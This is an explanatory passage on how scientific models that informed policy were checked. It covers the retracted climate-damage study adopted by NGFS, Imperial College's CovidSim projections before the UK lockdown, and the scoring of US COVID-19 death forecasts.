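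Most earlier work used national data and average temperatures. The Potsdam team used smaller regions, and added rainfall and day-to-day swings in temperature. They also estimated how long a change in climate keeps slowing growth. In simplified form, their equation was

growth in year t = b₀C(t) + b₁C(t−1) + … + b₁₀C(t−10) + other factors

C is the change in a climate variable, such as average temperature, in a given year. Each b is the effect of that change on growth some number of years later.

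The estimated damage depends heavily on the later terms. Suppose a region warms permanently by 1°C and its growth is half a percentage point lower in the first year. If the effect ends there, the region is 0.5% poorer than it would have been. If growth is also half a point lower in each of the next ten years, the region ends up about 5% poorer. If growth never recovers, the region is 22% poorer after 50 years. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz allowed for effects lasting up to ten years. Ju and colleagues call the persistence of these effects "an unresolved question".

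The paper projected that by 2049 incomes would be 19% lower than without further climate change, with a likely range of 11% to 29%. The 19% is a population-weighted average across regions, so a poor region counts as much as a rich one with the same number of people. The projected damage was $38 trillion a year, about six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. By 2100, the projected income loss was 62% if emissions went unchecked.

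### How the network adopted it

NGFS had been considering a new damage function since the previous version of its scenarios. The old function, by Matthias Kalkuhl and Wenz, was from 2020 and used only average temperature. In its overview of the fifth version, NGFS (2024) reported that the projected loss of world output in 2050 had risen from 2% to 7% if the world reaches net zero emissions by mid-century, and from 5% to 15% under current policies. Most of the increase came from the persistence effects.

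The new function differed from the old one by more than these figures show. NGFS had used deliberately pessimistic assumptions with the old function because it thought that function probably underestimated the losses. With the new function it switched to median assumptions, a change that on its own would have lowered the estimates.

The network published a wide uncertainty range and warned that its scenarios left out tipping points, migration and long-term adaptation. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO's *New NGFS scenarios* placed the new loss estimates in the upper part of the range in the literature. Others thought the estimates were too low. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, objected in *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* that the scenarios still assumed smooth, gradual damage.

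*Nature*'s reviewers had examined the paper before publication, but nobody had validated its projections. The network also had close ties to the paper's authors. PIK belongs to the group of research institutes that builds the scenarios, and Wenz had co-written both the old damage function and the new one. These ties are not evidence of bad faith, and researchers who know a field well often both produce estimates and help apply them. But the ties made a check by outsiders more valuable.

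### Uzbekistan and the neighboring regions

The first critique appeared in *Nature* on August 6, 2025. Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, had removed one country at a time from the data and rerun the analysis. The Daily Herald reported that the projections barely changed until the researchers removed Uzbekistan. The projected loss then fell from 62% to 23% in 2100 and from 19% to 6% in 2050, according to The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*.

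In the data, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by almost 90% in 2000. The Central Asian news agency Fergana noted that World Bank figures put the country's annual growth over the past 40 years between −0.2% and 7.7%. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the mistake to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports that adjust incomes for local prices. Someone had converted them into local currency at the market exchange rate, which makes no such adjustment, so they came out far too high. The figures from 2000 onward came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency and were on a normal scale, so the switch between the two sources looked like an economic collapse.

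One small country could distort a global result because a standard regression minimizes squared errors, so a growth figure that is 90 percentage points off counts as much as 900 figures that are each 3 points off. The equation also included up to ten years of earlier weather, so its estimates could fit the false collapse to patterns in that weather. The same estimates then applied to the rest of the world.

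Hsiang and his students found this without new outcome data, by leaving out one country at a time. NGFS or its modelers could have run this routine check on the same data before November 2024.

A week later *Nature* published a second critique, by Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself. He argued that the paper's uncertainty ranges were too narrow because it treated regions as independent, when many of their economies rise and fall together.

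If regions come in groups of m, and the correlation between any two in a group is r, the true standard error of a simple average is √(1 + (m − 1)r) times the one calculated by assuming that regions are independent. With ten regions to a group and a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty range should be about 2.3 times as wide. Schötz concluded that the paper's results were "statistically insignificant when properly corrected".

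### The revision and the retraction

The Potsdam researchers released a revised analysis on the day the first critique appeared. They corrected the Uzbek data and dropped growth figures that compared two data sources. They also added a term for economic trends unrelated to climate and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometers apart.

| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Income loss by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
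| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Annual damage | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |

"The core findings hold," PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) announced.

The new central estimate is hard to interpret. Removing Uzbekistan from the original model cut the mid-century loss to 6%, while correcting the Uzbek data and changing the model cut it only to 17%. PIK's summary combines the effects of the data correction and the model changes, so it does not show how much of the 17% depends on the new modeling choices, which the authors made after seeing the critique. PIK says the revised model is less sensitive to Uzbekistan and that its estimates without the country now fall inside the main uncertainty range, but that range is also wider than before.

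Schötz also criticized the revision. He told Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks withdrawn papers, that it "still ignores many strong correlations" between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied that the correlations weakened with distance.

The revised range of 6% to 31% does not refute Schötz, even though it excludes zero. It is a "likely" range, which in climate science usually means one with about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value. Researchers normally test significance with a 95% range, which would be roughly twice as wide. On a rough calculation, the original 95% range would have just excluded zero, but the revised one would include it, running from about −7% to 44%.

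*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) said that they and the institute took "full responsibility" and would submit a new version for peer review. In *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (2025), Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and frequent critic of climate research, accused *Nature* of waiting more than 18 months to act after first learning that the paper was fatally flawed. If he is right about the timing, the journal knew of the problem months before NGFS adopted the damage function.

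The authors maintain that climate damage is substantial and outweighs the cost of preventing it. The critics' numbers are compatible with this, since a third of the original damage estimate would still be about twice the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. *Climate economics isn't broken*, an article from the climate institute of the French business school EDHEC, adds that the institute's researchers used different data and found losses of the same order of magnitude. But 6% and 17% are arguably of the same order of magnitude too, and a bank preparing for losses needs to know which is closer to the truth. The article also mentions another criticism, from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, that adding up so many years of delayed effects probably exaggerated the damage.

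### The defense that scenarios are not forecasts

NGFS first warned users in a notice dated August 22, 2025, which said that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". This was the authors' own assessment, and nobody had yet peer reviewed the revised work. The notice also left out the critics' finding that removing Uzbekistan from the data cut the estimated losses by about two-thirds. By November, NGFS had dropped the phrase about limited impacts and told users to take the academic debate into account.

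On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) said in a statement that its scenarios "are not forecasts". It listed the outputs that did not depend on the paper, including the short-term scenarios and most estimates of transition risk. It also announced an independent scientific advisory committee and promised an updated method for the next version, due at the end of 2026.

The defense is fair for emissions, which depend on what governments do, but the damage function can be wrong whatever they do. An evaluator could test it by entering the actual change in climate, much as Hausfather and colleagues did with forcing, although economic losses are far harder to measure.

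A better argument is that a stress test does not need to use the most likely outcome. A supervisor could reasonably ask banks to prepare for a 15% loss even if a 5% loss were more probable. But NGFS had chosen median assumptions, which suit a central estimate better than a worst case. In its November 2024 presentation, NGFS also said that the scenarios "now more accurately reflect current reality" and gave the new damage function as the reason.

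### Whether any supervisor acted on the number

There is no public evidence that a supervisor changed a capital requirement, or any other rule, because of the new damage function. Supervisors often set requirements for individual banks in private, however, so a change could have gone unreported. The supervisory exercises that Forvis Mazars lists all used earlier versions of the scenarios. The first critique came only nine months after the function's adoption, which left little time to design and run a stress test. Outside banking, The Times of Central Asia reported that US government agencies and the World Bank had used the study's projections in financial planning, but it did not name a decision that changed.

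A future damage function could affect banks more directly. In September 2026 NGFS published an updated guide for supervisors that includes capital buffers among the possible tools for dealing with climate risk (De Meulemeester, 2026, *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks*). These buffers are extra funds that banks must hold against losses. If a supervisor based the size of a buffer on projected damage, an error like the one in the Uzbek data could change how much money banks have to set aside.

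As of early December 2026, NGFS had not released the next version of the scenarios or said publicly which damage function it would use. PIK is still helping to build the new version under a project that runs until December 31, according to PIK's *NGFS VI*.

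## The Imperial College simulation and the lockdowns of March 2020

Central banks seem to have learned about their faulty damage function before any supervisor acted on it, but the British government had less time in March 2020, when it had to respond to COVID-19 using simulations of an epidemic that had barely begun. The best known came from the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. On March 16, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the virus. A week later, the United Kingdom went into lockdown.

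### How CovidSim works

Many epidemic models are compartmental, meaning they track how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered and calculate how fast people move between these groups. CovidSim, the program behind Report 9, is an individual-based model, which tracks every person separately. Ferguson (2023) explained it to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*.

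The program divides a map of Great Britain into squares one kilometer wide and fills them with imaginary people whose ages and households match the census. It assigns them to schools, universities and workplaces, and the modelers use commuting data to set how far people travel. They then infect a few people and run the program forward in short steps. In outline, everyone who is still susceptible faces a risk from each setting:

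λ = λ(home) + λ(school or work) + λ(community)

chance of catching the virus in one step = 1 − e^(−λΔt)

λ is the risk per day and Δt is the length of the step in days. Each part of λ rises with the number of infectious people the person meets in that setting. If λ is 0.02, the chance over a whole day is about 2%, and the program draws a random number to decide whether the person catches the virus. Further random draws, with odds that depend on age, decide who enters hospital, needs intensive care or dies.

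The modelers simulate a policy by changing people's contacts. Closing schools removes the risk at school but increases contact at home. Household quarantine keeps an infected person's family at home too. A compartmental model can't represent this directly because it doesn't include families, so it can only lower the average contact rate.

Ferguson had developed the simulation for pandemic influenza. He first used it to ask whether health authorities could stop a new flu strain where it emerged, and then whether antiviral drugs, quarantine and school closures could lessen the impact of a pandemic. The code dates from 2005 and 2006, and the team later adapted it for Ebola. Reusing it for COVID-19 was reasonable, because respiratory viruses spread through the same kinds of contact. In early 2020 the team mainly added a detailed account of hospital care and deaths.

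The team also kept some assumptions from influenza. It had no good data on where people caught the new virus, so it assumed that the relative risks at home, school and work were similar to those for flu. It also assumed that children were as susceptible as adults. Children under 14 turned out to be less susceptible to the first variant, so Report 9 probably overestimated the effect of closing schools, especially primary schools.

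### Where the 510,000 came from

The headline figure depends mainly on how many people catch the virus and what share of them die. That share was hard to estimate in early 2020 because Chinese doctors were mostly testing the sickest patients. Ferguson's team addressed this problem by using data from 12 flights that took foreigners home from Wuhan. Everyone on board was tested, with or without symptoms, and the results suggested that about 1% of the city's people were infected at the peak.

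If infected people test positive for two weeks, the official count included one infection in 19. The team estimated that 18% of the counted cases were dying, so the death rate among everyone infected was about 18% ÷ 19, or roughly 0.9%. With more data, the estimate for China fell to 0.7%. The estimate for Britain was higher, at 0.9% with a range of 0.4% to 1.4%, because its population is older.

The other main input was the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. With R₀ at 2.4, the simulated virus infected 81% of the population before it ran out of people to infect. Great Britain had about 66 million people, so

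66 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 480,000 deaths

This estimate is close to the published figure and can be made without simulating households. Ferguson's team later reran its UK scenarios with a simpler compartmental model and got almost identical results. The detail in CovidSim was useful for comparing policies.

Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. Under mitigation, the virus keeps spreading, but more slowly, until enough people are immune. Under suppression, people cut their contacts so much that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and the epidemic shrinks. The best mitigation package combined isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine of their households and a large cut in contacts for people over 70. In the simulation, it roughly halved deaths, but patients at the peak still needed eight times as many critical care beds as hospitals could provide,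 even after expanding. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

Report 9 did not simulate the lockdown that followed. Its strictest package included school and university closures, a 75% cut in social contacts outside home and work, and a 25% cut in contacts at work. Ferguson says this was closer to what the government announced between March 16 and 20 than to the stay-at-home order of March 23. The report therefore does not estimate how much a legal order would add to voluntary distancing.

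### Why the early inputs mattered

Early in an epidemic, cases multiply by 2^(t/d) in t days, where d is the doubling time. Over three weeks they grow about 18-fold if they double every five days and 128-fold if they double every three. A government that plans for five-day doubling when cases are doubling every three days will therefore face about seven times as many cases as it expected.

British officials could not tell which rate was right. Between March 9 and 16, total confirmed cases rose from 319 to 1,543, which implies a doubling time of about three days. But daily testing was also rising steeply, so some of the increase came from finding cases that earlier testing would have missed. Ferguson used hospital admissions from later in the month to estimate a doubling time of about four days. The scenarios in Report 9 had doubling times ranging from 3.8 to 5 days.

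The data on how far the epidemic had already spread were a bigger problem. Until early March, the UK mainly tested travelers and their contacts. A detailed case list from March 11 included only 16 hospital patients without a link to travel. Ten days later, a nearly complete count recorded 2,156 COVID-19 patients in hospital. Ferguson calculates that the earlier data missed more than 90% of hospital cases, so the epidemic was about two weeks further along than it appeared.

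These errors mattered much more for some results than for others. In the simplest epidemic model, the share of people eventually infected, z, satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

Without any measures, about 80% of people catch the virus if R₀ is 2 and about 94% if it is 3, so total deaths rise by less than a fifth. But stopping the epidemic requires blocking a share 1 − 1/R₀ of transmission, which is half when R₀ is 2 and two-thirds when it is 3. An error in R₀ that hardly changes the projected deaths can therefore make the model wrong about whether a set of restrictions would work. Ferguson says that at the reproduction number his team later estimated, only the strictest package in Report 9 would have suppressed the epidemic.

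His statement compares many of the report's inputs with later evidence:

| Input | Report 9 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reproduction number | 2.0 to 2.6 | About 2.8 to 3 |
| Infected people who die | 0.9% | 0.9% to 1.6% in the first wave |
| Infected people who need hospital | 4.4% | About 3% |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 10 days | Substantially shorter |

The low end of the range for deaths excludes care homes. Several estimates that include them are slightly above the team's upper limit of 1.4%, so the 2020 figure may have been too low. Critics who accused the team of inflating the death rate were wrong.

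The team overestimated the need for hospital care, but mitigation would still have overwhelmed hospitals. If 3% of infected people had needed a hospital bed and intensive care stays had been half as long as the team assumed, demand would have peaked at about 2.7 times capacity instead of eight times.

### What the modeling changed in government

The simulations reached ministers through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of scientists. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the inquiry's report on political decisions, describes how Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, explained the science to the prime minister. Ferguson says he never discussed the pandemic with a minister.

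His team showed SAGE on February 25 that strict measures might push the reproduction number below 1. Whitty worried that this could delay the epidemic until winter, when hospitals are busiest. For the next two weeks SAGE mostly asked for ways to flatten the peak without causing a second one. Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine both modeled such plans. According to a summary of their work completed by March 3, demand for beds would still greatly exceed supply.

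Officials called a 1% death rate the "reasonable worst case". Ferguson considered it the likely case, and he thinks the label may have made the danger seem less real. On March 10 he asked the Downing Street officials at SAGE if they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like.

Three days later he asked NHS England representatives whether the country's hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation plans. They said no. New hospital data were also starting to show how far the virus had spread. On March 14 Ferguson sent slides comparing mitigation with suppression, which he believes senior ministers saw the next morning. The government received Report 9 on March 16, and it became public at 5 p.m. that day. Ferguson thinks the government had in effect already changed course on March 15.

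According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by March 13 that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated and that slowing the virus would not protect hospitals. Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* the inquiry's view that the earlier attempt to contain the virus had failed by March 12, but that scientists did not advise abandoning it because they didn't know how widely the virus had spread.

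Report 9 explained a change of strategy that was already under way. Earlier runs of the same model had helped cause that change, along with the London School's work, the new hospital data and the answer from NHS England. Hospital data influenced the final step to lockdown more than CovidSim did. On March 20, Ferguson projected from the growth in admissions that London's hospitals would run out of beds within two weeks, and he believes this projection was pivotal to the lockdown decision three days later.

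The inquiry judged SAGE's advice to be of high quality but limited by the government's failure to state clear objectives. Ferguson's account supports this. The modelers spent crucial weeks refining mitigation because officials had asked about it, and he held back from pressing for suppression because he did not think scientists should choose policy.

### Tests of the code

Once CovidSim was famous, outsiders wanted to know if they could trust it. Imperial reorganized the code with help from Microsoft and the software platform GitHub, and published it in April 2020 without releasing the original version. John Carmack, a video game developer who worked on the cleanup, partially verified the code, reporting that most of the bugs he saw were in parts of the program that were not switched on.

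Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then ran the new version on Report 9's scenarios. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* reports that his results were identical to those Ferguson had got from the same code, and mostly within 5% of the figures in Report 9. The small differences from Report 9 arose because its figures came from a single run, while the new ones averaged ten, and because the team had changed the population file and the way the program assigned people to places.

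Eglen's check answered the criticism that nobody could reproduce the results, but a model with a death rate ten times too high would also have passed.

A group at the University of Edinburgh also reproduced the main results. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) found that total deaths varied by around 5%, and the date of the peak by about five days, between runs that differed only in their random numbers.

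Uncertainty about the inputs mattered far more than chance. In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) examined the program's 940 parameters and identified 19 that affected the results most. Uncertainty in the output could be up to three times as large as uncertainty in these parameters, so a 10% uncertainty in the inputs could become an uncertainty of about 30% in the number of deaths. Report 9 varied R₀ and the thresholds for starting and stopping restrictions, but not most other inputs. Ferguson says the team would have tested more scenarios if it had had time.

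Modelers advising SAGE also compared the results of different research groups, and Ferguson describes this as their main form of validation. Such comparisons can catch mistakes in one group's program, but not mistakes that all the groups share.

### Comparisons with deaths

Rice and colleagues also compared the model's forecasts with actual deaths. They set it to match the number of deaths by April 9, ran Report 9's strictest package in place of the real lockdown, and tried different reproduction numbers. Values between 3.0 and 3.5 fitted best. They concluded that CovidSim would have forecast the first wave well if its users had started with a reproduction number of about 3.5.

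This is evidence about outcomes, but it is weaker than a successful forecast because the Edinburgh group chose the reproduction number after seeing the deaths. That makes the exercise closer to fitting than to a hindcast, and the group acknowledges that changing other parameters might also have matched the data. Edeling and colleagues, who also compared the model with observed deaths, found that it was substantially biased and described the data poorly. The two results are compatible, since the model reproduced the first wave only with an R₀ well above any value in Report 9. It would not have predicted that wave with the inputs available in March.

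Rice and colleagues attracted more attention for finding that, in simulations, adding school closures to isolation, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70 increased the total number of deaths. The closures suppressed the first wave so well that most people were still susceptible when the restrictions ended. The virus then spread among the young and reached older people just as they stopped distancing. Without the closures, more young people would have caught the virus early, while older people were still distancing.

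The result was already in Report 9's tables. It follows from the assumptions that restrictions would last about three months and that no vaccine would arrive. But the UK began vaccinating in December 2020, so people whose infections had been delayed had a chance of protection. When the paper came out, one expert told the Science Media Centre that readers might wrongly apply such findings to the second wave.

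Nobody can directly test the projection of 510,000 deaths, because Britain acted to stop the virus spreading unchecked, partly in response to such projections. Ferguson points to Bulgaria, which lifted most restrictions after an early lockdown. Excess deaths there reached 0.25% of the population in November and December 2020, and another 0.2% the following spring. The combined share of Great Britain's population would be about 300,000 people. Bulgaria differs from Britain in many ways, but its losses make a British death toll in the hundreds of thousands plausible.

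The least realistic assumption behind the projection of 510,000 deaths was that people would carry on as normal while thousands died every day. Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's, argued in March 2020 that frightened people would cut their contacts without being told to. His paper projected that this would prolong the epidemic to as long as 18 months. Ferguson doubted it, and he notes that later waves in countries such as Bulgaria were short.

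Sweden is a harder case for the modelers. Critics often say Imperial predicted 42,000 deaths there without a lockdown. Ferguson replies that his team had compared suppression with mitigation, and that Swedes achieved suppression with few legal orders by cutting their contacts almost as much as Danes did. He is right about what the team modeled. But a government choosing between advice and orders needs to know how people will respond to advice, which the model could not predict.

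### When infections began to fall

The statistician Simon Wood argued that infections in the UK were already falling before the lockdown of March 23. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021), he worked backward from deaths. If f(s) is the number of people who catch a fatal infection on day s, and p is the share of them who die after a given delay, then the deaths on day t are

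D(t) = Σ f(s) × p(t − s)

Wood estimated the number of fatal infections each day from daily deaths and hospital studies of the delay between infection and death. By his estimate, fatal infections peaked some days before the UK lockdown. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they began to fall only a day or two later than in the UK.

Some people die within two weeks of infection and others after more than a month, so many different infection curves would produce nearly the same deaths. Wood chose among them partly by assuming that infections change smoothly. A sudden drop on March 24 could therefore look like a gentler decline that started earlier.

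Imperial's researchers reached the opposite conclusion in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (2021), by Knock, Whittles and colleagues. They fitted a newer compartmental model, SirCovid, to hospital admissions, antibody surveys and test results as well as deaths. In their results, only national lockdown consistently kept the reproduction number below 1.

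Wood and Ernst Wit rebuilt that model for *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021). They pointed out that Knock and colleagues let transmission change direction only on selected dates, mostly dates of government action. When Wood and Wit removed this restriction and corrected two assumed delays, they found that the reproduction number had probably fallen below 1 some days before lockdown.

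Hospital data narrow the disagreement. The number of new COVID-19 patients in English hospitals rose from 2,836 in the week of March 16 to 9,117 the week after. People entered hospital about nine days after infection on average, so infections were still growing quickly in the middle of the month. They could have peaked just before or just after March 23. Ferguson adds that a planning scenario from late March assumed a larger effect from the measures of March 16, and actual deaths then rose above the scenario's peak. This is some evidence against Wood's view, though the scenario had other errors. Random surveys of infection could have settled the question, but the UK began them only after the first wave had peaked.

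Wood and Wit do not claim that restrictions were useless. By March 23 the government had told people to avoid unnecessary contact and had closed pubs and schools. If infections were falling by then, those measures and people's own caution had probably been enough to stop the epidemic growing.

### The inquiry's estimate of an earlier lockdown

The inquiry found that the government should have imposed lockdown a week earlier, on March 16, and that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 1. *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (Tanner, 2025) gives the reduction as 48%. The estimate comes from Ferguson's team and matches that of Knock and colleagues, who calculated that an earlier lockdown would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their range for deaths under the earlier lockdown was 15,900 to 38,400, so it could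 have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. The inquiry's summary gives only the central figure. Ferguson's statement also gives 48%, but for deaths up to the end of November.

Like the social cost of carbon, the 23,000 figure is a difference between the real world and one that nobody can observe. It also depends on the disputed claim that lockdown reversed the epidemic's growth. Wood and Wit concluded that the Imperial model gave no sound basis for calculating how many people would have died if lockdown had started on a different date. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who accuse the inquiry of treating speculative modeling as historical fact.

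They have a point about the precision of the number. The case for acting earlier is stronger, because it does not depend on which measure stopped the growth in infections. When infections double every four days, a week's delay more than triples them, so introducing whatever worked sooner would have saved many lives. The inquiry says that if the measures of March 16 had come earlier, the country might not have needed a mandatory lockdown. That fits Wood's results better than it fits a model in which only lockdown worked.

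## Short-term pandemic forecasts and how they scored

Forecasts of next week's deaths can be checked a week later, unlike estimates of how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved. Dozens of American research groups published such forecasts during the pandemic. In March 2020, the White House cited one group's forecasts before any outsider had tested them. From April, teams could submit their forecasts to a public archive, where researchers scored them as deaths were reported.

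### A curve borrowed from Wuhan

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, published its first forecasts in late March 2020. It wanted to tell each state how many hospital beds and ventilators it would need over the next four months. Unlike CovidSim, its model did not simulate infections. It assumed that total deaths in every place would follow an S-shaped curve:

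D(t) = (p / 2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

D(t) is deaths per person up to day t, p is the final death rate, β is the day on which daily deaths peak, and α sets how steeply they rise. The function erf increases smoothly from −1 to 1, so D increases from 0 to p.

IHME fitted the curve to each state's deaths so far. Most states had too few deaths to show where the peak would be, so IHME relied on data from places the virus had reached earlier. At first only Wuhan had passed its peak, and IHME used the time between Wuhan's restrictions and its peak to estimate when each state would reach its own. In April it added data from regions of Italy and Spain.

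With this equation, daily deaths fall exactly as fast as they rose. If a state's deaths climb from 10 a day to a peak of 100 in two weeks, the equation predicts that they will be back to 10 a day two weeks after the peak. In much of the United States, deaths fell far more slowly than they had risen. If the decline takes twice as long as the rise, the state ends up with 50% more deaths in total than the equation predicts.

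Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning as We Go* that speakers at White House press conferences cited IHME's work, including on March 31. It is hard to find a federal decision that depended on IHME alone. When President Trump extended the distancing guidelines on March 29, he cited the 2.2 million deaths projected in Report 9. IHME more clearly affected what people expected. On April 8 it lowered its forecast to about 60,000 deaths by early August, with a range of 31,000 to 127,000. The next day Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, said the toll looked more like 60,000 than the 100,000 or more that officials had warned of. The death count passed 60,000 before the end of April and 150,000 by early August.

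In *Caution Warranted*, a commentary published in a medical journal that April, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) had objected that the curve did not model how infections spread and that it assumed distancing would work in American states much as it had in Wuhan.

### The first tests

Marchant and colleagues compared the model's forecasts with the deaths each state reported, without assessing how the model worked. The 95% intervals for one-day-ahead forecasts contained the reported number in only 27% of states on March 30, 33% on March 31, 24% on April 1 and 49% on April 2.

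Some of this was probably noise in the reporting. On Monday, March 30, 47% of states reported fewer deaths than their interval allowed, and on Tuesday 51% reported more. A delay in counting weekend deaths could cause that reversal even if the forecast of the underlying trend were right. Four days of data from one epidemic are also limited evidence. But IHME presented its intervals as ranges for daily deaths, so they should have allowed for reporting delays. The forecasts also got worse closer to the date being forecast. For April 1, 43% of states reported deaths within the intervals published three days before, but only 24% did so for the intervals published the day before.

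IHME revised the model several times in April, and the coverage of its one-day forecast intervals rose to between 74% and 100%. Marchant and colleagues found that the central estimates were no more accurate than before and that the intervals were much wider. They doubted whether a hospital planner could use intervals that wide.

In early May IHME combined its curve model with a compartmental model, and the intervals narrowed again. Coverage fell to 45% on the first day and 23% two days later, when 71% of states had fewer deaths than the lower bound of their forecast interval. IHME had overcorrected for a fortnight of forecasts that were mostly too low.

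By the autumn IHME was relying on a compartmental model, which Reiner, Barber and colleagues (2020) describe in *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*. It projected about 511,000 American deaths by the end of February 2021, assuming that states would reimpose distancing orders once daily deaths passed eight per million people. The actual count was about 513,000, but the match was partly luck, because many states passed that threshold during the winter without reimposing orders.

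*A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) examined four models that forecast daily deaths in New York State from late March to early June 2020. Only 10.2% of their predictions came within 10% of the true figure, and none of the four was clearly better than the others. The state's governor, Andrew Cuomo, gave up on projections, saying that "we all failed at that business". The paper recommended that forecasters and officials agree in advance on how to test the models, as doctors do before a clinical trial.

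Rival modelers also ran their own tests. A team at Google Cloud reported in *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020) that its forecasts of state deaths beat IHME's on all six dates compared. The result may well be correct, but the team chose the comparison.

### How the Forecast Hub worked

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in early April 2020. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

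Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) explain the rules in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. Each week, teams forecast the same quantities, such as the number of deaths each state would report in each of the next four weeks. A full forecast contained 23 quantiles, which are levels that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%. Teams filed their forecasts in a public archive by a weekly deadline, so they could not improve them unnoticed once the deaths were known. About 6% of the files were submitted or changed more than a day late, and their teams attested that they were fixing coding errors and had used no newer data. The Hub also announced which death counts it would use for scoring.

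Every model was compared with a deliberately simple baseline, and a model that can't beat that baseline adds nothing. The baseline predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's and took its range from past week-to-week changes.

The score rewards narrow intervals but punishes misses. For a single interval running from l to u, it is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance between the outcome and the interval)

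The last term is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside, so it is 0.05 for a 95% interval, and each death by which the interval misses adds 40 points to the score. Suppose one team's 95% interval is 40 to 60 deaths and another's is 20 to 80. If 50 people die, the teams score 20 and 60, and the lower score is better. If 30 people die, the first team scores 20 + 40 × 10 = 420 and the second still scores 60. Over many weeks, a team does best by publishing the range it believes. The Hub combined the scores for several intervals with the error of the central estimate into a weighted interval score.

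Each week the Hub also combined the submissions into one forecast, called an ensemble, which CDC used in its public statements. At first the Hub averaged the models' predictions at each quantile. In July 2020 it switched to the median, which protects the result from a single extreme forecast. If three models put the top of the range at 100, 120 and 900 deaths, the average is 373 and the median is 120.

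### The record on deaths

Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. These are five of them, with each model's error shown as a share of the baseline's:

| Model | Error relative to baseline | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| IHME | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |

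The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline and was the only one to beat it in every location. Its lead over the best single model was small, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which model that would be. A health department that picked a single model might have ended up with one of the nine, out of 28, that were no better than the baseline. The combined forecast was less likely than any other model to be the best in a given week and state, but it was the only one to finish in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

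IHME's place in the table fairly summarizes its later work. Its error was about a fifth lower than the baseline's, so its central estimates were useful, but its uncertainty ranges were still far too narrow.

Accuracy fell as teams forecast further ahead. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts, and in the two models that forecast up to 20 weeks ahead, error at 20 weeks was roughly three to four times the one-week error. But the baseline got worse even faster. Only 11 models beat it at one week, but 19 did at four weeks, so the forecasts were more useful at the longer range.

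Averages over 79 weeks obscure how the models performed in the weeks that mattered most to hospitals. Models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In some waves, including North Dakota's in late 2020 and Florida's in summer 2021, the combined forecast's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes.

The evaluation was not strictly independent, because the Massachusetts laboratory and the CDC had built the combined forecast and many of the competing modelers were co-authors. This matters less here because the forecasts and scoring code are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

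### Why CDC stopped publishing case forecasts

Deaths are relatively easy to forecast because people test positive some time before they die, so a rise in cases usually comes before a rise in deaths. Case forecasts would be more useful to officials because they would show a wave coming sooner. The CDC began posting the combined case forecast in August 2020.

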